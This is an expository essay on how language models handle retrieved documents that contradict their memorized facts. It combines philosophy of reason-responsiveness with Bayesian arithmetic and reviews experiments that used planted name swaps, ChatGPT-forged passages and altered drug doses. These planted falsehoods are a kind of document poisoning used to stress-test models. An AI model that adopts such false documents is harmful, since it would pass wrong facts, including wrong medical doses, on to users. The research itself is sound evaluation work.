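# Conflicts between documents and memorized facts as a test of whether language models respond to evidence

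## What it means to respond to evidence, and how a contradicting document tests it

A large language model is a program trained to predict text, and it learns many facts from the enormous body of writing it is trained on. If someone asks when the Eiffel Tower opened, a typical model answers 1889 without looking anything up. Researchers use the term parametric knowledge for what a model can answer from its parameters alone. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. A model can also draw on its context, the text it receives along with the question, such as a document, search results or earlier conversation. Many products automatically search a collection for passages related to the question and add them to the context, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

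The two sources can disagree, which is called a knowledge conflict. Suppose the search turns up a travel page that gives the opening year as 1887, which is really the year construction began. The model now has 1889 from training and 1887 from the page, and must give one answer. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) opens with two cases in which the model wrongly followed the page over its own better knowledge, repeating a joke from a forum thread in one and a satirical article in the other.

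Such conflicts matter to engineers because retrieval is meant to correct stale or missing knowledge, and it can do that only if the model sometimes follows the document over its memory. When it should do so is much less clear, and Augenstein (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge*, lists the question among those that research has neglected. Conflicts are also useful as experiments because the model's answer shows whether it followed its memory or the document, which a correct answer can't show when the two agree. A researcher can then ask whether the evidence justified following that source.

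### Reasons for believing and reasons for answering

Philosophers call the capacity to respond to evidence theoretical reason-responsiveness, which means forming and revising beliefs because of considerations that bear on whether they are true. The word "theoretical" distinguishes it from practical reason, which weighs considerations for and against doing something. On the account preferred in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Practical Reason* entry, both kinds of reasoning address what one ought to do or think, but reasons for belief are typically evidence, meaning things that make a claim more likely to be true.

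A reward can get someone to say something without getting them to believe it. The philosopher McHugh, in *Attitudinal Control*, imagines someone who stands to gain a great deal by believing that the sky is green. That person may want the belief and try hard to acquire it, but will fail, because the reward is not evidence of the sky's color. The same reward would easily get them to *say* that the sky is green.

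This distinction needs care with language models because they produce only outputs. An answer or a stated probability can be belief-like, meaning that one may treat it as expressing a belief without assuming that the model has any, or it can simply comply with a request. If a page says that a tower opened in 1887, a model asked "According to this page, when did the tower open?" should answer 1887, and a model that does so has not been misled. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) therefore separates experiments in which the task's wording determines which source to follow, experiments in which the model simply reads one document and answers, and experiments in which the model first commits to its trained answer and then sees the contradiction. The model's choice of source can show something about its sensitivity to evidence only when the wording leaves that choice open.

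In practice, it can be hard to tell whether a model is treating a document as evidence or following an implied request to answer from it. A user who pastes a document above a question has given no instruction but may well expect an answer based on the document, so a model that goes along with it could be interpreting the request correctly. Asking how probable it is that the tower opened in 1889 reduces the ambiguity somewhat, because that question is harder to interpret as a request for a summary.

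### Receptivity and reactivity

Responding to reasons takes two abilities, receptivity and reactivity, and either can fail without the other. Receptivity is the ability to recognize which considerations are reasons, and reactivity is the ability to turn that recognition into choice and action. Fischer and Ravizza (2012) drew this distinction in *Moral Responsibility for Actions*, a chapter of a book first published in 1998, to explain what control people must have over their actions to be morally responsible for them. They argued that the action must come from a process of the person's own, which they call a mechanism, and that this mechanism must respond to reasons. People with a compulsion to wash their hands may be receptive enough to see that a hundredth wash is pointless, but wash anyway because their reactivity fails.

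Both abilities, recognizing reasons and acting on them, concern what would happen if circumstances were different. *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini, 2008) gives the example of someone who buys a concert ticket for $50. To test whether the buyer was receptive to reasons, we ask whether the same buyer, deciding in the same way, would have seen a price of $5 million as a sufficient reason not to buy. One such case is not enough. A buyer who balked at $5 million but saw nothing wrong with $6 million would be baffling, so Fischer and Ravizza require that the cases in which a person recognizes reasons form an understandable pattern. For reactivity, they require only one case in which the person recognizes a sufficient reason and acts on it, because they hold that a mechanism able to react to one reason can react to any. Many critics reject that claim.

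McHugh applies the distinction between receptivity and reactivity to belief. A paranoid delusion is a failure of receptivity, since the person cannot recognize anything as counting against it and explains away every objection. A prejudice that someone sincerely disowns but still seems to hold is a failure of reactivity, since the person sees that nothing supports it, yet it persists. A language model could fail in similar ways. One model might read the satirical article, give no sign of noticing anything odd, and repeat its content as fact. Another might write that the article looks like satire but still give the article's answer. Because their final answers are identical, an experiment has to ask for an assessment of the document as well as an answer to tell them apart. Even then, the written assessment may not reflect what caused the answer.

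On McHugh's account, responsiveness lies in behavior across a range of situations, so no single answer can establish it. Philosophers mostly have to guess how a person would have responded in other situations, but an experimenter can test this in a language model by asking the same model the same question in a fresh session with the document altered, attributed to someone else, or removed.

Models may not respond to contradicting documents in an understandable pattern. Augenstein's group gave models documents that contradicted what they had learned, and compared facts that never change with facts that change over time or depend on one's viewpoint. The documents swayed the models more readily on the facts that never change, even though one would expect a new value to be more credible where change is possible. This looks irrational, but the group measured how far the model's spread of answers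 shifted, and an answer that was already uncertain may have had less room to shift.

An agent can also respond to reasons in general but miss a particular one. Todd and Tognazzini invent a man called Tony who recognizes everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except one person's. Tony passes Fischer and Ravizza's test because his receptivity to reasons is regular enough overall, but he cannot see the one reason that matters when he slaps that person. Similarly, a model could respond sensibly to dates and statistics but not to signs that a source is joking. Good results with one kind of evidence are therefore weak grounds for expecting good results with another.

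### How far a document should move an answer

A model that responds to evidence changes its answer when given good evidence against it and keeps its answer when the evidence is bad or absent, so a test has to include both kinds of case. If every document in an experiment were accurate, a model could score perfectly without responding to evidence, by always adopting the document's answer. If every document were false, it could do the same on questions it already had right by never adopting the document's answer.

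Engineers have nevertheless built systems on each of the fixed policies. *Don't Pick a Winner* describes one family of methods that trusts the context and uses the model's knowledge only to fill gaps or locate conflicts, and another that generates from memory and loses the information in correct documents. A cleverer method, AdaCAD, compares the model's probabilities for the next word with and without the document, and pushes the answer more strongly toward the document when they differ more. But the size of the difference doesn't show whether the model or the document is wrong. On the benchmark in *Don't Pick a Winner*, it was the same whether or not the model was right, so AdaCAD pushed hardest toward the document where the document was wrong.

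What is missing is a standard for how much movement a document deserves. Bayes' rule supplies one, and it is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a confidence of 90% is odds of 9 to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003) entry gives the rule in this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

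The likelihood ratio, or Bayes factor, measures the strength of the evidence. It is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the rival claim is true. The odds before seeing the evidence are the prior odds, and the odds afterward are the posterior odds.

Suppose 1889 and 1887 are the only candidates for the year the Eiffel Tower opened, and the travel page comes from a source that is right 95% of the time. The page had a 95% chance of giving 1887 if the tower opened that year and a 5% chance if it opened in 1889, so it favors 1887 by 19 to 1. A model that was 90% confident in 1889 started with odds of 9 to 1 for that year. The page changes those odds to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%, so the model should now answer 1887. If the model was 99% confident, its odds fall from 99:1 to 99:19, or about 84%, and it should still answer 1889. The table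 adds a model with no initial preference between the two years and two less reliable sources.

| Confidence in 1889 before reading | After a page from a source right 95% of the time | Right 70% of the time | Right 50% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 30% | 50% |
| 90% | 32% | 79% | 90% |
| 99% | 84% | 98% | 99% |

A model over-defers when it moves further toward the context than the evidence warrants, and over-resists when it moves less far. A model that drops from 90% to 5% has over-deferred, even though its new answer is the one it should give. It has based its confidence only on the source's track record, which would be right only for a reader with no prior opinion. A model that stays at 99% after reading the 95% source has over-resisted, even though 1889 is still its best answer. Counting how often answers flip misses both mistakes. It also doesn't show whether a model was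 right to keep its answer unless the experimenter knows how confident the model was beforehand.

That prior has to come from asking the model without the document. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (2026) frames the comparison as a prior from the model's own knowledge against a posterior given the retrieved text, but its procedure asks for the model's own answer while the text is already in view. The paper acknowledges that this yields a prior reported under that prompt, which the text may already have influenced.

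The reliability figure is even harder to get, because few documents arrive with a known accuracy. *Don't Pick a Winner* argues that a system needs an estimate of how often contexts are right where it operates, along with evidence that distinguishes the two sources in the particular case. A document's content can supply some of that evidence. For example, a drug dose many times the usual one, the kind of value the ClashEval experiment inserted into documents, is a reason to doubt the document. When neither the experimenter nor the model has any basis for a reliability figure, the experimenter can judge only the direction and rough size of the model's shift, because there is no exact number to compare it with.

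Considering only two candidate years was a simplification. *Data Fusion* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2015), a study of how to merge databases that contradict one another, allows for any number of wrong values. If a source has accuracy A and its errors are spread evenly over n wrong values, it gives any particular wrong one with probability (1 − A)/n. Its evidence for the value it gives is therefore nA/(1 − A) to 1. At 95% accuracy, this is the familiar 19 to 1 with one wrong value and 190 to 1 with ten.

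A single page giving 1887 should lower confidence in 1889 by about the same amount whether there is one possible wrong year or ten. If the 10% that the model did not place on 1889 is spread evenly across ten other years, 1887 starts at only 1%. That low start nearly cancels the stronger evidence, so confidence in 1889 ends at about 31%, much as before. The number of possible wrong years matters more when a second source, equally accurate and independent, also gives 1887. Confidence in 1889 then falls to about 2.4% with two candidates and about 0.25% with ten possible wrong years, because two careless sources would seldom give the same wrong year by chance.

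Both assumptions in that calculation can fail. Errors often cluster, and 1887 is an easy mistake to make because construction began that year. If half of all wrong pages gave it, the ratio for one page would be 38 to 1 instead of 190 to 1. Sources also copy each other. In an example from Dong and colleagues, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Two of the databases had copied from a third, and a majority vote got three of the five researchers wrong. *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, an essay by the philosopher Michael Huemer, states the general condition in terms of witnesses. Given what the first witness has asserted, the second must be more likely to agree if the claim is true than if it is false, which is not the case when one witness merely repeats the same assertion.

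### Evidence against a claim and evidence against its source

The travel page is rebutting evidence against the answer 1889 because it supports a different answer. Undercutting evidence gives reason to doubt the grounds for a belief without showing whether the belief is true. In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) give an example of rebutting evidence in which someone remembers leaving a phone on the dining table, looks, and finds the table bare. Their example of undercutting evidence is learning that a source is unreliable, which is a reason to be suspicious of what it provides next.

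Suppose the travel page carries a notice that a faulty program filled in its dates. In Bayesian terms, the notice lowers the page's likelihood ratio. If it lowers the source's accuracy from 95% to 70%, the page favors 1887 by only 7 to 3, and a model that began 90% confident in 1889 should end at 79%. If it lowers the accuracy to 50%, the page favors neither date, so the model should end at 90% and no higher.

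Overshooting in that way is a natural mistake. Hofmann, in *Rational belief, reflection, and undercutting defeat*, imagines a child who has learned to read a thermometer and whose parent says to ignore it when a red light is on. The child may conclude that when the light is on, the temperature is *not* what the thermometer shows, which treats an undercutter as a rebutter. Undercutting evidence can also apply to memory. For example, a note saying that a question is about something that changed after the model's training gives the model less reason to trust its own answer, but doesn't support any other answer.

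*When Text and Numbers Disagree* (2026) includes a test of this kind for language models. A passage of text and a set of numbers describe the same period but point to opposite conclusions. One of them is marked as unreliable, and the other is always correct. A model that picks the right conclusion has plausibly used the mark, but the test cannot show whether it discounted the weaker source by the right amount, because the model only chooses between two conclusions.

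How much such a success would prove is disputed. Melis and Monsó take it as a sign of reflection, because the subject must treat information as evidence and judge it likely to mislead. They look for distrust that carries over to a new setting, not just a habit of ignoring a source that has misled the subject before. Vervet monkeys come close. After hearing repeated false alarms in one monkey's voice, they also paid less attention to a different alarm call from that monkey, although they did not ignore it altogether. Hofmann doubts that reflection is necessary, since a simple disposition to stop relying on the thermometer when the light is red would be enough. He also denies that a rational believer must be able to handle undercutting evidence, and treats the ability to form beliefs for good reasons as more basic. On his view, a model that failed every undercutting test could still be responding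 to ordinary reasons.

### Why a rational answer can be false

This approach judges an answer by the evidence rather than the facts. Fogal and Worsnip (2021), in *Which Reasons?*, defend that choice with two versions of a well-known example. In one, a barman serves you a glass of petrol that looks and smells like the gin and tonic you ordered. In the other, the glass looks and smells like petrol and stands in a mechanic's garage, but you still believe it is gin and tonic. In both cases, the facts give you the same strong reason not to drink, and your beliefs give you the same reason to drink. Only your evidence differs, and that difference makes drinking reasonable in the first case but not in the second. They conclude that being reasonable most plausibly means responding to evidence-relative reasons, the reasons that a person's evidence supplies.

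A language model's evidence is what its training and context provide. If an experimenter plants a false date in a convincing imitation of a reliable source, the model may have no way to tell that the date is false. A model that was 90% confident in its memorized date and switches to the planted one is wrong but reasonable, like the drinker in the bar. A model that repeats a satirical article full of absurdities is less reasonable, and closer to the drinker in the garage. A test that scores only accuracy would penalize both errors equally.

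Obeying Bayes' rule does not by itself make an answer reasonable. The rule determines the posterior from the prior and the likelihood ratio, but it does not require the prior to be justified. Fogal and Worsnip distinguish whether a person's attitudes are coherent from whether the evidence supports them. They describe a man who believes that he is Superman, that Superman can fly, and therefore that he can fly. His beliefs are coherent, but the evidence doesn't support them. Similarly, if a model starts out 99% confident in a false date, with nothing in its training to warrant that confidence, and moves to 84% after reading the page, it has updated correctly from an unjustified prior.

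## Swapped names and fluent forgeries: why early experiments disagreed

Two early experiments on knowledge conflicts seemed to reach opposite results. In 2021, researchers changed a name in a passage and found that models often still gave the answer they had memorized. In 2023, another group gave models well-written passages arguing for a different answer, and the models usually accepted them. The two groups used different kinds of passages and differently trained models, and both differences affected the results. Later work showed that the wording of the prompt matters at least as much.

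### Changing one name in a passage

*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) used a method called entity substitution. In one example, the question is whom the United States fought in World War I, and the accompanying passage says that the country declared war on Germany in April 1917. A program replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan" throughout the passage. If the model still answers "Germany", it has presumably relied on memory, because the passage no longer contains that answer. In the main experiment, the program drew each replacement at random from answers of the same type, swapping people for people and dates for dates.

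The model was T5, which is much smaller than today's chatbots. Longpre and colleagues trained it to answer questions from a collection called Natural Questions, giving it one retrieved passage with each. They then tested it on altered passages, using only questions that it had answered correctly from the original passage. Each new answer was the original one, the substitute, or something else. They summarized the results with a memorization ratio:

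memorization ratio = original answers ÷ (original answers + substitute answers)

The model gave the original answer up to 20% of the time, depending on the set of test questions. A version trained on questions about news articles did so up to 75% of the time. These results gave models a reputation for sticking to memorized answers, though the Natural Questions model followed the altered passage more often than its memory. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (Chen, Zhang and Choi, 2022) cites figures of 17% for the original answer and 47% for the substitute, so the original made up 27% of the cases in which the model gave one of the two. The remaining 36% of answers matched neither. For example, when a passage claimed that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model answered "the oiled bird". *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* mistakenly gives 47% as the share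 of cases in which models ignored the document, which makes the early disagreement look larger than it was.

The model relied on memory mainly for questions from its training set, where the ratio was 29.5%. The ratio was only 1.5% on new questions whose answers had never appeared in that set. But a low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a model is open to correction. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the model may not have known the original answer. Longpre and colleagues had checked only that it could answer when given the original passage, where it could have read the answer.

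They also treated the substitute as the ideal answer. That makes sense for a system meant to report what its documents say, but a passage claiming that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917 is poor evidence about the war. Anyone who knows a little history should still answer "Germany". Another of their tests suggests that the model was somewhat sensitive to absurdity. When the program replaced a date or number with a name, the model kept its original answer at least 83% of the time on familiar questions. But a random replacement is either absurd or not, so it can't show how large an error must be before a model rejects it. ClashEval later tested this.

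### What the models had learned about passages

Real systems usually retrieve many passages, so Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a T5-based system that reads up to 100 at once. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it. The memorization ratio fell to 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA.

*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* attributes this drop to the volume of evidence, but Chen and colleagues' results point to training instead. On Natural Questions, a system trained with 100 passages per question but tested with one had a ratio of 1.5%, compared with 14.1% for a system trained and tested with one. The retrieved text contained the correct answer 89% of the time with 100 passages and 48.5% with one. A system trained on text that nearly always contains the answer can learn to rely on that text. Consistent with this, Longpre and colleagues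 had found that training with less relevant passages made their model rely more on memory.

These systems seem to have learned to trust passages in general, which is sensible when the sources have been reliable, but not to judge the particular passage they are given. Chen and colleagues changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East", about an American football team, to say that the team did *not* win. When they edited every sentence containing the answer, the system still gave that answer 71% of the time. When systems seemed to follow a passage, they may therefore often have been picking out a date or name of the right kind.

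In another test, they altered a random half of the passages that contained the answer. On Natural Questions, the system gave the original answer 52% of the time and the substitute 25%. They concluded that the system uses memory to break ties. This is consistent with Bayes' rule, because equally strong evidence on each side cancels out and leaves the prior to determine the answer. The system's confidence was less reasonable. Turning half the supporting passages into contradicting ones should almost always make a reader less sure, but the probability the system gave to the correct answer fell in only about half the cases on Natural Questions and 70% on TriviaQA.

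### Passages written to persuade

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, suspected that swapping names failed to persuade models because it left the passage incoherent. In one of their examples, the altered passage gives London as the capital of the United States but still mentions the Washington Monument, and ChatGPT answers "Washington D.C." This is reasonable because the monument is evidence for the original answer.

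They therefore had ChatGPT write the contradicting passages from scratch. They first asked each of eight models a question with no document, and recorded its answer and explanation. They then chose a rival answer and told ChatGPT to invent realistic evidence for it. One forged passage credits an opera by Vivaldi to Yasunori Mitsuda, a composer of video game soundtracks, and describes his commission, an interview with him and a 2019 premiere in Milan. The researchers discarded questions on which a model changed its answer after rereading its own explanation, since its memory was evidently not firm. In the test, the model chose between its remembered answer, the rival answer and "uncertain".

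The same models mostly kept their answers when given passages with swapped names, but mostly gave them up when given a forged passage. With two forged passages and no passage supporting their original answer, the memorization ratio was 3.7% for ChatGPT, 8.9% for GPT-4 and 15.8% for Google's PaLM 2. The questions came from PopQA, which covers people, places and creative works, such as who directed a film. Xie and colleagues tested both kinds of passage on the same models, so differences between models can't explain the contrast.

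Xie and colleagues attribute the contrast to coherence, but the forgeries also supplied more evidence. An interview and a premiere would be good grounds for believing that Mitsuda wrote the opera, and the model had no way to check whether they were real, so following the passage could be reasonable even when its answer was false. The passage's answer was often true, because the models' memories were poor on these questions. GPT-4 answered only 50.8% of PopQA correctly without a document. When a model's memory was wrong, the researchers wrote the conflicting passage to support the correct answer, so a model that switched to it corrected a mistake.

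The models also resisted some forgeries for understandable reasons. Xie and colleagues examined 50 cases in which a model kept its answer, and traced 34 of them to ambiguous passages, leading questions or conflicts with common sense, such as a claim that snow is black.

Other results are harder to defend as reasonable responses to evidence. Xie and colleagues gave models one passage supporting their remembered answer and one contradicting it. The 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 kept its remembered answer 33% of the time when the supporting passage came first and 83% when it came last, although the order of the passages is normally no evidence for either answer. Order affected GPT-4 much less, with rates of 61% and 63%.

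Both kinds of passage are artificial, which limits what they can show about ordinary use. When Augenstein's group collected real claims and the evidence retrieved for them, direct conflicts were rare, and models rejected the evidence less often than synthetic tests suggest.

### One sentence against five models

*Three Regimes*, by the independent researcher Pruthvinath Jeripity Venkata, looks for the explanation in the prompt. Venkata divided 450 PopQA questions into three equal groups by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For each question, a program picked a wrong answer of the same type as the correct one and stated it in one plain sentence, such as "The director of Supercock is David Nutter." The film's real director is Gus Trikonis.

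Five models first answered the questions with no document, then answered them again in fresh sessions with the contradicting sentence immediately before the question. In a further test, the conversation began with the question and the model's own earlier answer. The next message said that a new source disagreed, gave the sentence, and repeated the question. In a separate test on 100 questions, the prompt instructed the models either to use only the document or to use their own knowledge. The study used 9,970 model calls in total.

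| Model | Correct with no document | Followed the sentence alone | Followed it after giving an answer | After giving an answer, best-known third only | Followed it when told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.0% | 99.1% | 85.1% | 71.7% | 7.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 62.0% | 98.4% | 84.0% | 71.0% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 46.2% | 97.6% | 96.0% | 94.5% | 11.8% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 49.1% | 84.7% | 72.5% | 53.8% | 50.6% |
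| DeepSeek V3 | 39.6% | 96.0% | 53.4% | 43.4% | 70.8% |

Changing the prompt's instructions had the largest effect of any change in the study. All five models followed the document essentially every time when the prompt told them to use only the document, but between 6% and 71% of the time when it told them to use their own knowledge.

When the sentence appeared alone, it made little difference how well known the fact was. Claude followed the sentence on 100% of the least-known questions and 98.7% of the best-known ones. After Claude had given its own answer, it followed the sentence on 95.3% of the least-known questions and 71.7% of the best-known ones. The other models, after answering, also followed the sentence less often on well-known facts than on little-known ones, although Gemini's difference was small and did not hold under every way of counting unclear replies. Quoting a model's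 earlier answer back to it after "You said", in the same message as the new sentence, had much less effect on some models. GPT-5.5 still followed the sentence 98.2% of the time.

Jeripity Venkata also tested whether models are more likely to stick to facts whose entries in Wikidata, an online database, people seldom edit. Edit counts did not predict this once the analysis accounted for popularity. But they were a crude measure, because they included changes to an entry that were unrelated to the fact in question.

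The study provides little evidence about longer documents, because each model saw only one sentence. It also doesn't test the paper's proposal that coherence explains the gap between the 2021 and 2023 results, because it never compared coherent and incoherent text. It does show that a model can follow an assertion that has no supporting detail. Xie and colleagues had found that detail was important when a model saw competing passages. ChatGPT chose the rival answer 56.7% of the time when each side had a full passage, but only 18.8% when the rival's passage was cut to the answer alone.

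The scoring was also rough. A program searched each reply for the names but ignored words shorter than six characters, so it could miss a short surname. It would presumably count "according to your sentence, David Nutter" as following, though that reply only reports what the sentence says. DeepSeek's replies matched neither name in about a quarter of the cases where it had already answered, which helps explain its low figure there. The exact rates come from a single author's work on one set of questions and are less reliable than the large differences between prompts. A separate study by the same author looks at the reasoning models give for such answers.

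### When trusting the sentence is reasonable

A high rate of following doesn't by itself show over-deference. Suppose a model is confident to degree *p* that its remembered director is right, and the source of the sentence is right with probability *A*. If the model considers all other directors equally likely and the source's errors are spread evenly, as in the Eiffel Tower example, Bayes' rule gives:

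odds of the remembered name against the stated name = *p*(1 − *A*) ÷ [(1 − *p*)*A*]

The stated name is the better answer whenever the source is more reliable than the model's memory (*A* > *p*), however many directors are possible.

For an obscure film, this can easily be true. If a model is 30% confident in the director it remembers and the source is right 70% of the time, the odds favor the stated name by about 5 to 1. The five models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly on their own, so following a moderately reliable source would often have been their best choice, but the experimenter had made the source wrong every time.

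A model should, however, be nearly certain that Christopher Nolan directed *The Dark Knight*, so it should reject an unsourced sentence naming someone else. A model that weighs evidence should therefore follow the sentence less often on well-known facts, but when the sentence appeared alone, four of the five models followed it almost as often on those facts as on obscure ones. Llama came closest to the expected pattern, following it on 94.7% of the least-known questions and 72.0% of the best-known ones. A few of Llama's refusals to follow the sentence had a further justification, because the program had sometimes picked impossible answers. One sentence named Shamshi-Adad I, an Assyrian king from around 1800 BCE, as the father of the American politician Rand Paul.

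### Evidence or an instruction?

The four models almost always agreed with the sentence, but they may have been following an implied request to answer from it rather than changing their beliefs. Xie and colleagues' experiment has a similar problem because its prompt asked models to answer "according to the given information and your knowledge", which at least invites them to use the passage.

The own-knowledge test supports this explanation up to a point. Given the same kind of sentence, Claude followed it on 11.8% of the least-known questions and none of the best-known ones, so the sentence had clearly not erased what Claude had learned in training. But the test doesn't show that Claude disbelieved the sentence, because the prompt warned that the document might contain errors and told the model to use its own knowledge "not the document". A person fully convinced by a newspaper correction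 can still tell you what they would have answered the day before. Both instructions told the model which source to report, so it never had to judge what was most likely true given everything it had seen.

The test in which models answered first left the choice of source open, but it introduced other problems. A model's earlier answer is not new evidence about who directed a film, so seeing it again should not make a contradicting sentence less convincing. Yet Claude followed the sentence 14 percentage points less often in this test. Seeing its earlier answer may have made Claude more likely to repeat it, or the announcement that a new source disagreed may have alerted Claude to the conflict. The study added the earlier answer and the announcement together, so we can't tell their effects apart. Testing the announcement without the earlier answer would have helped distinguish them.

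Obedience can't be the whole explanation, because a passage can influence a model's answers even when the model is told to ignore it. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) told models to answer from their own knowledge and counted an answer as correct if it matched the one the model had consistently given beforehand. GPT-5.2 scored 89.2% when the passage agreed with its earlier answer, 71.8% when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% when the passage contradicted it plausibly. In one example, the model's earlier answer was that a boulder from an asteroid impact carved the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. The plausible passage attributed the grooves to Mars's gravity, and the implausible one attributed them to a dance party.

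The passages therefore influenced the model even though it was instructed not to use them, and the more believable ones influenced it more. This looks more like a response to evidence than following the instructions would have. Sun and colleagues saw the same pattern when they varied the strength of the instructions, so the wording was not the cause. But a model that cannot keep a passage out of its answer when told to does not fully control how it uses evidence. The result also doesn't show that the passages influenced GPT-5.2 too much. Many of the questions came from collections in which more than one answer is acceptable, so some of the plausible passages may have been good reasons to change its answer.

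The most direct test so far is *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026). Luo and colleagues reused some of Xie and colleagues' forged passages on five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. To exclude obscure facts, they kept only questions that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a passage. They then put the passage before the question and asked for a short justification and an answer, without telling the models to rely on the passage. The models still usually followed the forged passages, but were much less likely to accept passages from another collection, whose claims more openly contradicted the facts.

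This result makes over-deference more likely, because the models had shown they knew these facts. By the rule above, a model with 95% confidence in its answer should switch only if the passage is more than 95% reliable, and nothing in the prompt indicated that it was. It is unclear how confident the models were, because a model can repeatedly give the right answer without being sure of it. The sample was also small, since Luo and colleagues began with only 50 questions from Xie and colleagues' collection.

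They also checked whether the justification mentioned that the passage contradicted what the model knew. Across all their test sets, only about a third of responses did. Models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, while most of those that adopted the forged answer didn't mention it. This omission doesn't show whether they believed the passage, because a model that treats the question as a reading exercise has no need to say that the text is wrong.

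## Documents with small and large errors: the ClashEval experiment

False documents can be absurd, like a passage claiming that the United States fought Taiwan in 1917, or hard to fault, like a forged interview about an opera. Many real mistakes fall between these, such as a misprinted dose or a date that is off by a decade. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested how large an error must be before a model rejects it. The study altered the same fact by different amounts and gave each version to the same models.

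### One fact, several wrong values

The experiment used 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote each question from a real page, such as an entry in a medical reference work, a Wikipedia article or a news report from March 2024. The researchers then changed the answer in the page's text. For doses, records and figures in the news, they multiplied the true number by each of ten factors from 0.1 to 10. They moved years by up to a century in either direction. Names and places had slight, significant and comical alterations, such as "Rob Greene", "Bilgorn Grevalle" and "Blob Lawnface" for "Bob Green".

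Six models of that time answered each question first without a document, then with the original page or an altered version. The standard prompt instructed them to answer using the retrieved text.

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for treating agitation in adults. The reference work gives 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg when it had no document. It corrected its answer to 30 mg when it was given the original page, and it also adopted 45 mg from an altered page. When the altered page gave 3, 12 or 300 mg, it answered 20 mg again.

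### Following wrong documents and ignoring right ones

A model can fail this test by replacing its own right answer with a document's wrong one, or by keeping its own wrong answer when the document is right. The table gives the results for questions on which either the model's own answer or the document's was right, but not both.

| Model | Own answer right: kept it | Own answer right: adopted the wrong document's | Own answer right: gave neither | Document right: followed it |
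|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 58.5% | 31.3% | 10.2% | 90.1% |
| Claude Sonnet | 43.6% | 40.1% | 16.3% | 88.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 38.8% | 49.0% | 12.2% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 32.7% | 60.8% | 6.5% | 90.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 23.7% | 62.6% | 13.7% | 84.1% |
| Llama 3 | 20.8% | 52.9% | 26.3% | 79.3% |

GPT-4o adopted the answers in incorrect documents almost twice as often as Claude Opus did. The two models followed correct documents equally often, so a general distrust of documents can't explain Opus's better result. Opus may have been better at spotting errors in the text, but a model could also do well by keeping the answers it was surest of, whatever the document contained.

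With the two kinds of case weighted equally, GPT-4o was right 61.5% of the time and Opus 74.3%. A model that always followed the document would score 50%, as would one that never did.

The best policy depends on how often the document is right, which in practice is rarely half the time. If Opus's rates stayed the same, it would make fewer mistakes than a system that always copied the document or one that always ignored it, as long as the document was right in between about 32% and 86% of conflicts. Above that range, always copying would be best, and below it, always ignoring would be.

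A 2026 rerun of ClashEval in *Don't Pick a Winner* illustrates the lower end. In its test set, 89% of the documents contained altered answers. Each right answer scored 1, each wrong answer −1 and each refusal 0. With Llama 3.1, GenRead, a method that ignores the document, scored best, partly because it declined to answer 62% of the questions. On the unaltered documents, GenRead scored 53.9 points below the paper's own method, on a scale from −100 to 100.

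Wu and colleagues also tried adding four more retrieved pages to the one with the altered answer. GPT-4o then adopted the wrong answer 38.3% of the time, down from 58.2% in the matching one-page test, and it still followed right documents 86.8% of the time. The extra pages may have repeated the true answer or made the false one less prominent. They helped Opus less, and it followed right documents 77.8% of the time, down from 90.1%.

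### Why 45 mg is believable and 300 mg is not

Bayes' rule explains why a careful reader would treat the olanzapine doses differently. Suppose the page's source is right 95% of the time and its errors are spread evenly over ten wrong values. The page then favors the value it gives by 190 to 1, as in the Eiffel Tower example. The starting odds in this table are invented, but a model that has memorized 20 mg should give 45 mg much higher starting odds than 300 mg.

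| Dose on the page | Odds of 20 mg against that dose before reading | After reading | GPT-4o's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 mg | 4 to 1 | 1 to 48 | 30 mg |
| 45 mg | 20 to 1 | 1 to 9.5 | 45 mg |
| 3 mg | 10,000 to 1 | 53 to 1 | 20 mg |
| 300 mg | 100,000 to 1 | 526 to 1 | 20 mg |

The page is equally strong evidence for the dose in every row, but the extreme doses were so improbable beforehand that the page isn't enough to make them believable. GPT-4o's answers match the table. Its answer of 45 mg was false but reasonable, because nothing on the page revealed the error. A model's overall rate of adopting wrong answers from documents therefore includes both small errors that no reader could have detected and tenfold errors that should have been obvious.

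GPT-4o rejected 12 mg but accepted 45 mg, although 12 is closer to 20 in both milligrams and proportion, so the distance between the two values does not fully explain its answers. One possible reason is that the question asks for a maximum. If a model has learned that some patients take 20 mg a day, a maximum of 45 mg is consistent with that fact, while a maximum of 12 mg conflicts with it.

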